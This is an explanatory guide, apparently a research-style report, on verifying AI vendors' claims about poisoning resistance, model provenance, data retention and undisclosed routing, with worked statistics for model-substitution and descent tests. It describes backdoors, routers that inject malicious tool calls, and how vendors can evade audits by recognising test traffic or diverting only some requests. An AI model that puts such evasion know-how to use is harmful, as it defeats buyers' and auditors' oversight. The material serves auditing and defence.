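# How to verify AI vendors' claims about data poisoning, fine-tuning provenance, data retention and hidden tool use

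## The four claims and what a buyer can see

A large language model is a program that responds to written requests by writing text or code and, increasingly, by carrying out tasks. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Many organisations that use such a model buy access to a hosted one, which runs on the vendor's computers. The buyer can reach it only by sending requests, usually through an application programming interface (API), a channel between programs. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can inspect them and run the model.

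Vendors of hosted models promise that their models resist tampering with the training data, that a model's origin is what they say it is, that nobody keeps the buyer's prompts, and that no undisclosed tool or company handles a request. Buyers have to take much of this on the vendor's word because it all happens on the vendor's side of the connection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Most of these promises, as sold, are not specific enough to verify in this sense.

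### The claims as vendors word them

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. If the planted behaviour appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, it is a backdoor. A vendor might write, "We train on carefully vetted data, so our models resist poisoning." A buyer cannot tell from this how much poisoned data the models are supposed to resist, or whether anyone has tried to poison them and failed. If the vendor started from another company's model, its vetting may cover only the last and smallest part of the training data.

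Fine-tuning provenance is the record of which base model, data and training steps produced the model on sale. The base model is the existing model that was trained further to make it. A vendor can honestly say that it trained its coding model in-house and still not mention the base model. In March 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the link after users spotted references to Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a Cursor vice president's statement that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. By that measure most of the training was Cursor's own, but a buyer whose rules exclude certain developers would still need to know who made the base model.

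The promise about storage is called zero data retention (ZDR). The vendor will not store prompts and responses after it has processed a request, subject to stated exceptions that vary by vendor. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls ZDR "a clear promise" but, in a footnote, excepts images that OpenAI's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. *Zero data retention*, from the French developer Mistral, limits the term to supported "stateless" calls, which work without any stored input. LiveKit, whose platform serves speech and language models to developers, applies ZDR to all of these models on every plan, and correctly notes that ZDR "is not a certification or a standard test". A buyer therefore cannot compare two vendors by checking that both offer ZDR.

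Hidden tool use covers searches, code runs, calls to other models and other actions that a vendor performs for a request without disclosing them. Suppose a vendor says, "Your request goes straight to the model you choose." It is unclear whether a safety filter that is itself a model, or a network company that decrypts traffic for the vendor, would count as a detour. OpenAI discloses in its developer documentation that it uses Cloudflare to decrypt requests to its US and European regional addresses. A vendor could claim that requests go straight to the model with or without disclosing such an arrangement, and the buyer would read the claim the same way.

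### One request from end to end

The buyer's view narrows quickly once a request leaves the buyer's own software.

| Point on the path | What happens there | What the buyer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's software | It assembles the model name, messages, instructions, tool permissions and settings | Everything that leaves the buyer's machine |
| Router (a company or program that passes the request on to one of several model hosts) | It decrypts the request, picks a host and forwards some version of the text | The router's settings and whatever it reports, but not the forwarded text |
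| Host (the company whose computers run the model) | It may add instructions, apply filters or reuse cached text before it runs a model | A model name and a usage count, both on the seller's word |
| Model | It works through intermediate reasoning and writes an answer | The answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning |
| Tools | Searches, code runs, other models and outside services do part of the work | The calls that the vendor chooses to list |
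| Logs and caches | Any company on the path can store the text | Nothing except the written policy |

Some buyers connect directly to a host, while others go through a router. The router ends the buyer's connection and opens a new one to the host. Each connection is encrypted, but the router holds the whole exchange as plain text between them, as both *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describe. The router also chooses the host. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, OpenRouter by default makes this choice for each request based on price, throughput, latency and reliability, so two identical requests a minute apart can go to different companies.

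The Cursor case shows that what a buyer can verify depends on which leg of a request's path they can observe. VentureBeat reported that, within hours of the launch, a developer used a small program on a local machine to intercept traffic leaving Cursor's software and found the model's identifier in an outgoing request. This worked because the identifier happened to travel over the one leg that a customer controls. A Cursor customer could not have observed the next leg, which came to light only because Moonshot mentioned it. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, the company said Cursor reached Kimi through another firm, Fireworks AI, under an authorised partnership.

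The response that comes back is ambiguous too. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 routers that offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. For one question to Astra, OpenAI's own API reported 36 input tokens (the word fragments by which vendors bill), while two of the routers reported 4,416 for the same request. Either a long block of hidden instructions or an inflated count would explain the difference, and the researchers could not tell which it was. When several intermediaries handle a request, even a definite fault in the response may not show who caused it.

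Buyers can't easily see the model's own work either. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured four of OpenAI's reasoning models of that time and found that the hidden reasoning used 25 to 46 times as many tokens as the visible answer. Vendors have reasons to hide this reasoning, since it is long and messy and competitors could copy from it. But the buyer pays for it and sees only the request, the final output and the vendor's figures. Data storage is the hardest to see, because a router or host can keep every conversation and still return perfect answers.

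### How a claim comes to be false

Some false claims are lies. Sun and colleagues assume a vendor that has no malice but wants to make a profit. Such a vendor can bill for more tokens and tool calls than it used, or substitute a cheaper model or tool without telling the buyer, and keep the difference. The buyer has no direct way to notice, so vendors have an incentive to cheat, whether or not a given vendor does.

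Other vendors say false things in good faith. A company that builds on somebody else's base model inherits whatever that model's training data contained, including any backdoor, and may never have seen the data. Its assurance that the model is clean can then be sincere, well documented and wrong. The same goes for storage. An engineer switches on a detailed log to chase a bug, forgets it, and the privacy team goes on repeating a policy that stopped being true that afternoon. (That is a made-up case, but it needs no bad intent from anybody.)

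Suppliers and intruders can also break a promise that the vendor meant to keep. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* cites a measurement by Liu and colleagues of 428 commodity routers, in which 9 injected malicious tool calls into responses and 18 abused login credentials passing through them. Those are only about 2% and 4% of the routers, but a buyer needs only one bad router to lose a credential. Honest operators are exposed too. Wu and colleagues point to a vulnerability in LiteLLM, widely used routing software, that could expose the credentials it manages. A vendor's promise may also not cover services that other companies provide. OpenRouter lets customers insist on hosts with a ZDR policy, but the setting governs only the routing of requests to models and doesn't cover a web search that the customer switches on.

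The cause of a false claim matters because each remedy addresses only some causes. A damages clause may deter a vendor from lying, but it cannot help one that doesn't know the truth. Staff interviews can expose confusion, but a practised liar will get through them. Brundage and colleagues account for this difference in their four audit levels, the higher of which aim to rule out deception as well as error. They consider the top two not yet feasible.

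### Access and evidence

How much anyone can find out depends first on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines the terms that most of the field now uses. Black-box access allows someone only to send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also allows them to inspect the model's weights and internal activity and to train it further. Grey-box access falls between the two and might include seeing the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, logs, documents and staff rather than the model itself.

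*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares black-box access with crash-testing a car. Access to the weights is like crash-testing the car and also examining every part. The paper adds that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the training method and settings, so an auditor who reads all of the data still cannot tell from it how the finished model behaves. That requires examining the model itself, which still won't reveal how its developers worked or what they intended.

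More access to a model does not always help verify these claims. Retention concerns the vendor's disks and logs, so even a complete copy of the weights would not show an auditor whether the vendor stored yesterday's prompts. The weights do help with finding a backdoor, since black-box tests are unreliable at finding failures that ordinary test inputs never trigger, as Casper and colleagues note. An ordinary buyer has only black-box access and whatever the vendor publishes. The vendor usually chooses that limit, and researchers disagree about how much more access an auditor should get.

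Evidence comes in four kinds. The first is documents, which include policies, contracts, training records and the technical records that travel with files. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists digital signatures, hashes and machine-readable bills of materials among the options. Documents are cheap and often worth having, but they prove less than they seem to. For example, a hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and a match shows that nobody has altered the file since the hash was computed. If an attacker poisoned the file before then, the hash will still match.

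In a behavioural test, the tester sends chosen inputs and compares the answers with what an honest system would give, or with those of a reference model, a trusted copy. Technical proofs rely on cryptography or special hardware. An attestation is a signed statement, produced by hardware, of which software is running on a machine. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation as stated without revealing its secret inputs. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router inside a sealed area of the processor, with the buyer's software withholding the text of a request until it has checked which code is running there. Such proofs give no assurance about anything outside the steps they cover. Sun and colleagues discuss vendors who would publish cryptographic fingerprints of their hidden reasoning so that an auditor could later check the bill, but a vendor that pads the reasoning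 before fingerprinting it would still pass the check.

The remaining kind is inspection, in which an auditor examines the vendor's model, storage systems and data and questions its staff. Only inspection lets the auditor trace a claim to whatever evidence bears on it. But Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks because vendors constantly change their systems, so they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds.

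### Rewriting a promise so that it can fail

This evidence is of little use for testing a claim as vague as "We don't keep your data." The buyer first has to establish which system the claim covers, which property is being claimed, what the exceptions are, how long it holds, which suppliers it binds and what finding would refute it. OpenAI's developer documentation is a realistic example to work through because it publicly answers many of these questions.

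What OpenAI retains depends heavily on which API functions the buyer uses. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or needed to prevent harm. Zero data retention (ZDR) removes customer content from those logs, but only for customers OpenAI has approved. It covers ordinary chat requests but not uploaded files, batch jobs or fine-tuning jobs, which may store content even when the customer has switched ZDR on.

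A vendor's claim should also define "keep". To save work on repeated prompts, OpenAI may hold encrypted intermediate data from a prompt on the machine that processed it for up to 24 hours, and a lawyer and an engineer might disagree about whether that counts as keeping it. OpenAI also makes exceptions. It keeps flagged images for manual review under every setting, and it reserves the right to withdraw particular models from ZDR for a particular customer, with advance written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Outside services that the buyer connects as tools follow their own retention policies.

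An illustrative rewrite, for an imaginary vendor with similar terms, might run:

> This claim applies from 1 January to 31 December 2027 to text-only chat requests that our account sends with zero data retention (ZDR) switched on and no outside tools connected. Once the response to such a request is complete, neither the vendor nor any subcontractor on the attached list stores the text of the prompt or response, or anything from which they could reconstruct it. The one exception is encrypted cache data, which may stay on the machine that ran the model for at most 24 hours. The vendor will notify us in writing before it withdraws a model from these terms. The claim is false if text from such a request exists in any log, database, backup or training set of the vendor or a listed subcontractor after the response is complete, or if cache data remains after 24 hours.

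This promises less than the original but is more useful because it defines in advance what each finding would mean, even though the buyer still can't see the logs. Suppose the buyer puts a canary in a prompt, such as a unique web link or password whose later use shows that someone read the message containing it. If somebody follows the link a month later, and the buyer has ruled out a leak on its own side, the vendor can't reply that the policy never covered that sort of request. Under "We don't keep your data", the vendor could argue that point at length.

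### What a pass is worth

The rewritten claim is that something never happens, so one stored prompt is enough to refute it. Failing to find stored prompts cannot prove it, however many are checked, because the next one might turn up. The same is true of the promises about poisoning and hidden tools. Testing is harder still when the system can detect a test. Cen and Alur hold that black-box results faithfully reflect how an AI system would behave in practice, whereas human recruiters can act differently when audited. That is reasonable for a model in isolation. Wu and colleagues assume instead that a router may handle different accounts and prompts differently and may recognise a test, which looks like the safer assumption for a commercial service whose vendor has something to hide.

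A buyer can still use a clean run of tests to estimate an upper limit on the fault rate. Suppose a buyer sends 300 independent probes and finds no fault. If the true fault rate on such probes were p, the chance of 300 clean results would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. The buyer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate on probes of this kind is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean probes gives roughly the same limit. At 100,000 similar requests a day, a 1% limit would still allow up to 1,000 faults. The limit also doesn't apply to inputs unlike the probes, so the test would not detect a backdoor that responds only to an odd phrase that none of the probes contained.

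For example, Wu and colleagues screened 3,332 routed answers to coding and set-up questions for injected malicious content, confirmed none, and calculated an upper limit of 0.09% on the rate of injection. They rightly caution that repeated prompts to the same services are not really independent and that the screening might have missed something. The requests were also harmless and involved no secrets, long histories or running tools, and an attacker might choose to act when those are present.

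It also matters how often a test errs, and in which direction. Its detection rate is how often it flags a real fault, and its false alarm rate is how often it flags a sound system. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test and compare it to court procedure. The auditor starts with a presumption, such as that the vendor complies, and whoever wants to overturn it has the burden of proof. The auditor's threshold for flagging a system determines the trade-off between missed faults and false alarms.

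A second example, also with invented numbers, shows why the detection rate matters so much. Suppose 2,000 vendors make the same claim, and it is false for 100 of them, or 5%. The test has a 5% false alarm rate, so it flags 95 of the 1,900 honest vendors and passes the other 1,805.

| | Test that catches 90% of faults | Test that catches 10% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that pass | 10 | 90 |
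| True claims that pass | 1,805 | 1,805 |
| Chance that a claim is false after a pass | about 0.6% | about 4.7% |
| Chance that a claim is false after a flag | about 49% | about 10% |

A pass on the good test cuts the buyer's doubt from 5% to about 0.6%, while a pass on the poor test cuts it only to about 4.7%. The vendor can print "passed independent testing" in either case. Repeating the poor test may not help, because it may miss the same faults every time.

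The bottom row shows that even on the good test, a flagged vendor is about as likely to be honest as not, because honest vendors far outnumber dishonest ones. A second flag, if its errors were independent of the first, would raise the chance that the claim is false to about 94%. A stored prompt in a log refutes a claim outright, but a statistical difference between two sets of answers is a reason to test again before accusing the vendor.

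A test's detection rate also depends on the kind of fault. Wu and colleagues took genuine GPT-6 Astra answers and, in simulation, replaced a quarter of them with answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model. Their accuracy test flagged every mixture. When they replaced the same proportion with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from Astra's own developer, the test flagged 4% of the mixtures. A vendor looking to save money quietly would have good reason to pick the second kind of substitute, so a buyer who hears that a test "catches 90% of faults" should ask which faults its designers tried it on.

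## Checking which model answers the requests

This check comes before the others because evidence about one model doesn't apply to another. A buyer might spend a week searching a hosted model for backdoors and find none. If the vendor then sends the buyer's real traffic to a different model, the results describe a model the buyer isn't using. The developer's safety tests and training records for the tested model would also be irrelevant.

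The simplest substitution is to sell a smaller or older model under the name of a better one. A host can also run a quantised copy, which costs less to run because it stores each weight in fewer bits (for example, 8 or 4 instead of 16). It can serve an altered fine-tune or add hidden instructions to every request. The developer can update a model without changing its name. A vendor can also make any of these changes for only some requests, which saves less money but is much harder to detect.

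Testers check which model a vendor is running by comparing its answers with those of a reference model. Asking the model for its name is not enough, because a hidden instruction can make one model call itself another, and a lower-precision copy gives the same name as the original. Before testing, the buyer has to decide which differences matter, because honest hosts also differ in their chips, default instructions and temperature, a setting for how much chance enters the choice of each word. A test for identical behaviour will flag some of these hosts, and a test loose enough to pass them will also pass some lower-precision copies.

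### Comparing two samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the check as a standard statistical problem of deciding whether two samples come from the same source. In their main experiments, the model had to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, each fragment 100 characters long. The tester collects about ten continuations of each fragment from the vendor and ten from the reference, or about 250 on each side, each up to 50 tokens long.

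The test scores how alike two continuations of the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then combines three averages:

> distance = (similarity within the reference's answers) + (similarity within the vendor's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two sets)

If one model wrote both sets of answers, the answers are as similar across the sets as within them, and the distance is close to zero. In an invented example where similarity is 0.30 within each set and 0.26 between them, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.08.

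To find out whether 0.08 is large, the tester draws both samples from the reference, computes the distance between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. The vendor fails if its distance exceeds 95% of these values. This sets the false alarm rate at 5% if an honest vendor would use the same settings as the reference. A tester who can't collect that many reference answers can instead repeatedly shuffle the two existing samples together, though this test may be weaker.

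With ten answers per prompt, the test's median detection rate was 77.4% across lower-precision copies and copies with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written). The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were not. However, many APIs return plain text rather than tokens, and the test is weaker when it compares text character by character. Comparing characters still detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of swaps between closely related models in Meta's Llama family and 7% of swaps to an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B, which is barely above the false alarm rate.

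Sending the same prompt ten times also stands out, so a vendor that wanted to cheat could detect the repeats and answer them with the genuine model.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the vendor each prompt only once. The tester uses 100 different prompts, taken from real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and has a local copy of the reference model write 100 answers to each.

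Each answer then gets a score for how predictable it is. At every step the reference model ranks all the tokens that could come next. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually came. The tester finds where the vendor's answer falls among the 100 local ones, so an answer that scores higher than 37 of them has a rank of 0.37. If the vendor runs the same model, the ranks for the 100 prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it doesn't, they tend to bunch. The tester sorts the *n* ranks from lowest to highest, calls the *i*-th one r(i), and measures the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

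> ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²

The vendor fails if an honest one would produce so large a value less than 5% of the time.

To measure how well the test detects partial substitution, Zhu and colleagues mixed genuine and substitute answers in every proportion from 0 to 100% and averaged the detection rates. For 4-bit copies of three small open-weight models, the averages were 39%, 59% and 64%. For 8-bit copies they were 5%, 5% and 13%, so for two of the three models the detection rate was no higher than the false alarm rate. Hidden instructions meant to bypass a model's safety training were much easier to detect, with averages of 86% to 90%. A genuine copy running on a different graphics chip failed the test in 6% to 9% of trials.

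A trivial difference can look like a substitution. In Zhu and colleagues' field results, one host left out the space at the start of each answer, and Gao and colleagues' test, which compares text position by position, flagged the host every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, that test flagged the host 21% of the time. The rank test had flagged the same host only 19% of the time with the space missing.

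The tester needs the reference model's weights to run the rank test, because the ranking step uses that model's own list of likely tokens. Gao and colleagues' method needs only answers from a trusted source. Testers therefore can't use the rank test to check closed models such as GPT and Claude, whose developers don't publish the weights. Zhu and colleagues haven't tried the test against a vendor that knows how it works and sends the substitute model only the prompts on which it would pass.

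### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

A buyer who reaches a closed model through a router can compare the router's answers with those from the developer's own API. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed for this case, called Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting. The test asks about obscure facts on which a model consistently gives the same answer, right or wrong, but other models often give a different one. When asked again, four reference models repeated 84% to 93% of these answers, while other models matched them only 44% to 79% of the time.

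The tester first has the reference model generate obscure numerical facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The tester then asks it for each number again under varied settings and keeps the questions with consistent answers. The tester can also drop any question that a cheap model answers the same way. Next, the tester runs the remaining questions on the reference model once more, measures how often its answers fail to match its earlier ones, and calculates a 99% upper confidence limit on its true mismatch rate. Finally, the tester asks the suspect service the same questions and counts the mismatches with the reference answers. The service fails if a model with a mismatch rate at that limit would produce at least that many mismatches less than 5% of the time.

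Fang and colleagues kept 224 questions for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the model answered 1.3% of them inconsistently. The upper limit on that rate is about 4.4%, and a service fails the check at about 16 mismatches, or 7% of the questions.

The test used 105 to 681 questions per model across 16 models, sending up to ten at a time. It caught all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials or in 28 more in September 2026, though 44 trials without one are still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 7%. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost $0.67. Finding the questions added a one-off cost of $7.07 for six flagship models. The test also worked through coding agents, with no false alarms in four trials, so a customer can run it on a finished product without API access.

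Fang and colleagues compared KBF with older tests in 30 trials on honest services, which they gave role instructions, different temperatures and retrieved documents. KBF raised no false alarms, while Gao and colleagues' test raised 29. But that test is meant to detect any change in the distribution of text, including changes caused by a role instruction or a new temperature, so most of the 29 alarms are false only if the buyer doesn't care about such changes. KBF's tolerance has a drawback, because it flagged none of nine hosts whose copies ran at 8-bit or 4-bit precision. A more sensitive question-by-question comparison distinguished four of the nine from the reference.

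A vendor could also try to recognise the questions. Fang and colleagues reworded them as ordinary queries, sent them one at a time without a fixed format, and still caught all ten substitutions they tried. They don't claim that their method works against a vendor that can recognise every question.

### When there is no trusted copy

Someone who buys a closed model directly from its developer has nothing to compare it with, because the developer's API is the reference. If the developer serves a weaker model than it advertises, none of these tests can detect it.

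The buyer can still compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues present this as a second use of their test, with an earlier sample from the API in place of the reference. The buyer saves the prompts, settings and full answers on the first day and repeats the same requests later. The comparison can refute a claim that the model hasn't changed, but it can't show that the model was the right one on the first day or tell an improvement from a downgrade. Whether the vendor had to announce the change depends on the contract.

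Frequent checks needn't cost much. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes two methods that use very short prompts and request a single token at a time. The first tracks the probability the model assigns to that token, so it requires an API that reports this probability. The second needs only the token. It uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to return either of two tokens, so a slight change in the model can change which one it returns.

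Fang and colleagues' repeat tests suggest how often such changes happen. All 16 models they tested still matched their original answers after seven weeks. By the ninth week, the answers from one of the larger models, Qwen3.5-397B, had shifted, and the researchers reproduced the shift on its developer's official API. After about six months, 10 of 11 services still matched, but GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.AI, contradicted its old answers 16.5% of the time, up from 4.2%. A buyer who compared a router's answers with the old GLM-5 answers would have accused the router of substituting another model, even though the reference service showed the same change.

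An auditor can also compare several hosts of the same closed model. Fang and colleagues sent one set of questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 through five hosts and got mismatch rates between 5.75% and 6.44%. Such similar rates make it unlikely that a single host is substituting another model, but the rates would also be similar if the developer had changed the model for everyone.

### How much of the pessimism holds up

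Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) were much more pessimistic in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, calling software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". They considered vendors that substitute smaller models or lower-precision copies, randomly mix genuine and substitute answers, or recognise benchmark questions and answer those with the genuine model. Tests on the models' text output needed many queries and failed to detect subtle substitutions. According to Zhu and colleagues, classifiers trained to recognise each model's writing style were among the tests that failed, because they could not identify lower-precision copies.

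The smaller the difference between two models' answers, the more requests a tester needs to tell them apart. Suppose some feature, such as opening with a particular word, appears in 50% of the genuine model's answers and 70% of the substitute's. About 50 requests are enough to detect the substitute nine times in ten, with a 5% false alarm rate. If the substitute's figure is 52%, the tester needs about 5,400, because a difference one tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many requests. This makes a lower-precision copy hard to detect, since it is built to behave almost exactly like the original. Differences also shrink when the vendor sends only some requests to the substitute. If it diverts a tenth of them, every average difference falls to a tenth of its size.

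Cai and colleagues found that ordinary variation between runs also defeats tests that compare output probabilities, which some APIs return and which carry much more information than text. Computers round intermediate results, and the order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on the hardware, the software and how many other requests it is processing. The same weights can therefore give slightly different probabilities for the same prompt. If a lower-precision copy of the model shifts the probabilities by no more than this, a tester can't distinguish it from the original. Averaging over repeated requests removes some of this variation, which helps to explain why Chauvin finds probabilities so sensitive to changes in one API over time. Averaging doesn't remove a constant difference in the probabilities caused by the tester and the vendor using different hardware.

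The later results support the pessimism about 8-bit copies, which Zhu and colleagues' test mostly missed and KBF does not detect. But KBF caught the wholesale replacement of an expensive model by a cheaper one every time, for less than a dollar, so the pessimism doesn't seem to hold there. The remedy Cai and colleagues prefer, hardware attestation, needs the vendor's cooperation.

### When the vendor diverts only some requests

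Partial diversion is easier to detect than the arithmetic about averages suggests, because a single answer can reveal it. If a vendor diverts 5% of requests at random and the tester can always recognise a diverted answer, the chance that none of 60 test requests is diverted is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%.

Real tests need far more requests. If only one diverted answer in three is recognisable, the tester needs about 180 requests for the same chance of a miss. Genuine answers sometimes look just as suspicious. If 2% of them do, one suspicious answer isn't enough to accuse the vendor, and the tester must show that there are more than genuine answers alone would explain. Doing that with a 5% false alarm rate and a 95% detection rate takes roughly 1,200 requests. These figures assume that the vendor diverts requests at random, but it may avoid diverting any from accounts that look like a tester's.

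*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test built on individual odd answers. It needs the weights of the claimed model. The tester runs each returned answer through a local copy and computes

> z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

where a token's surprise is higher the less likely the model was to write it. An honest host's unusual settings shift the scores of the whole batch together. The tester therefore looks for the one temperature at which the scores centre on zero, which absorbs most of that shift, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. The threshold for this count comes from running the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking the most lenient result. The list has to be realistic. The developer of one tested model penalises repeated words on its own service, and that service passes only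 because the list includes such penalties.

The test flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. The detection rates below are for 200 ordinary requests with answers of up to 400 tokens.

| Claimed model | Substitute | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
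| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B, a cheaper sibling | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows of the table are for the same substitute model on two different hosts, so a host's settings can hide a diversion almost completely. With the same list of legitimate configurations, adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' and Zhu and colleagues' tests never detected a 10% diversion in 200 short-answer requests. Finding most of the real substitutions in the table would cost under $0.16 in API charges per audit, but a seller who substituted last year's version of the same model might well go undetected.

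Without the weights, a tester can detect substitution only when the vendor diverts a larger share of requests. In simulations with stored answers, KBF reached a 95% detection rate when the vendor diverted 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model, or 22% to 55% to a model of the same class. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test that exploits the different biases models show when they make up random numbers. The tester first runs a trial on known models to decide how many requests to send, then asks the vendor's model for coin flips, digits or short random strings. For pairs of models that the trial had shown to be distinguishable, the test detected a 30% diversion 85% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. However, a vendor could easily learn to recognise a stream of requests for random digits.

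### What testers have found on the market

Estimates of how common substitution is vary widely. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama services from nine companies and flagged 11. Percy Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, which was one of the nine and passed every test. The paper discloses this interest and states that none of the companies saw the results before publication. Together had also disclosed that it used quantisation, so passing this test doesn't establish that a model runs at full precision.

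A flag doesn't prove fraud either. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same model and found differences in 14, which they attribute to precision and low-level software. They also cite *Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 study of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of services failed a fingerprint check. The choice of chip or temperature can't explain why one service sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a very small open-weight model.

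At the other extreme, BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) reports 625 test runs on 171 services over two weeks in April 2026. Ten services gave at least one sign of substitution, and 2 of the 149 with enough data did so repeatedly. BazaarLink is a commercial site with its own detection software and data on resellers, so it has a stake in how buyers see this market. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of honest services would flag eight or nine out of 171, so the ten are weak evidence of substitution, though the two repeated cases are stronger. BazaarLink cautions that a service may treat test traffic differently from normal traffic, which would make the reported figures too low.

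Fang and colleagues flagged 12 of 42 services on eleven resale platforms. Ten of the 12 claimed to offer Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the survey, while every service selling GPT-5.4 passed. Seven platforms offered Opus at two prices. The test flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one. We would expect this pattern if sellers were substituting other models to save money, but the test can't identify those models.

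## Checking where a model came from and how it was fine-tuned

A buyer who knows which model answers the requests may still not know how the vendor made it. A vendor might say, "We built our legal assistant on Llama and fine-tuned it on licensed court records." Those two claims need different evidence. The claim about Llama is easier to check, because fine-tuning usually leaves much of the base model's behaviour in place and a tester can compare the two models' answers. The claim about court records is harder to check, because an outsider can sometimes show that the vendor trained on particular documents, but not that it trained on nothing else.

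### What the paperwork establishes

A model card is a developer's description of a model, covering its intended use, its performance and sometimes the models it was built from. Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues pointed out in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) that cards record these origins poorly. At the time, cards on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, were free text, so a program could not reliably identify the original models from them.

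Wang and colleagues searched by hand for medical models that use PLIP, a model that links pathology images with text. Part of PLIP's training data came from LAION-5B, a huge web image collection in which the Stanford Internet Observatory found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in December 2023. They found four published medical models that use PLIP and may have inherited its problems. Checking each model took at least two hours of reading, and the whole search took more than 60 hours. The developers of such models may have done nothing wrong at the time, since a fault in a base model can be discovered long after others have built on it.

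A bill of materials would shorten that search. It is a machine-readable list of what went into a product, such as the base model, datasets and software. If every product had one, a buyer could quickly find which were affected by a newly discovered fault. But the vendor writes the list and can leave out an entry by mistake or on purpose.

A digital signature shows whose key signed a file and, like a matching hash, that nobody has altered the file since. It protects the buyer against tampering on the file's way from the vendor, but not against a vendor that signs a list misstating the model's history. The buyer of a hosted model can't even check that the signed model file is the one the vendor runs. The paperwork is still worth asking for, because if it names a base model, a test can refute that claim.

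### Comparing a model with its alleged parent

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test of descent that needs only the models' answers. It has four steps:

1. Choose random short prompts that have no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" is useless, because almost any model will add "be".
2. Send the prompts to the suspect model, the alleged parent and several controls, which are models with similar abilities that are known not to be the suspect's ancestors. Keep only the first token of each answer.
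3. Calculate how often the suspect's token matches the parent's, and how often it matches each control's.
4. For each control, test whether the suspect agrees with the parent more often than with that control, by more than chance would explain.

In an invented example with 1,000 prompts, the suspect agrees with the alleged parent on 62% of them and with the closest control on 41%. Treating the two rates as independent, the tester divides the difference by its standard error:

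> z = (0.62 − 0.41) / √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1000 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 1000) ≈ 9.6

If there were no real difference, a z-score above about 1.6 would occur less than 5% of the time, so 9.6 is very strong evidence of one. The rates aren't independent, since they come from the same prompts, but even the least favourable correlation between them would leave a z-score of about 6.9.

The tester repeats this comparison for every control, and each repetition adds another chance of a fluke, so Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The tester converts each z-score into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten controls, the smallest must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The tester reports descent only if every comparison passes.

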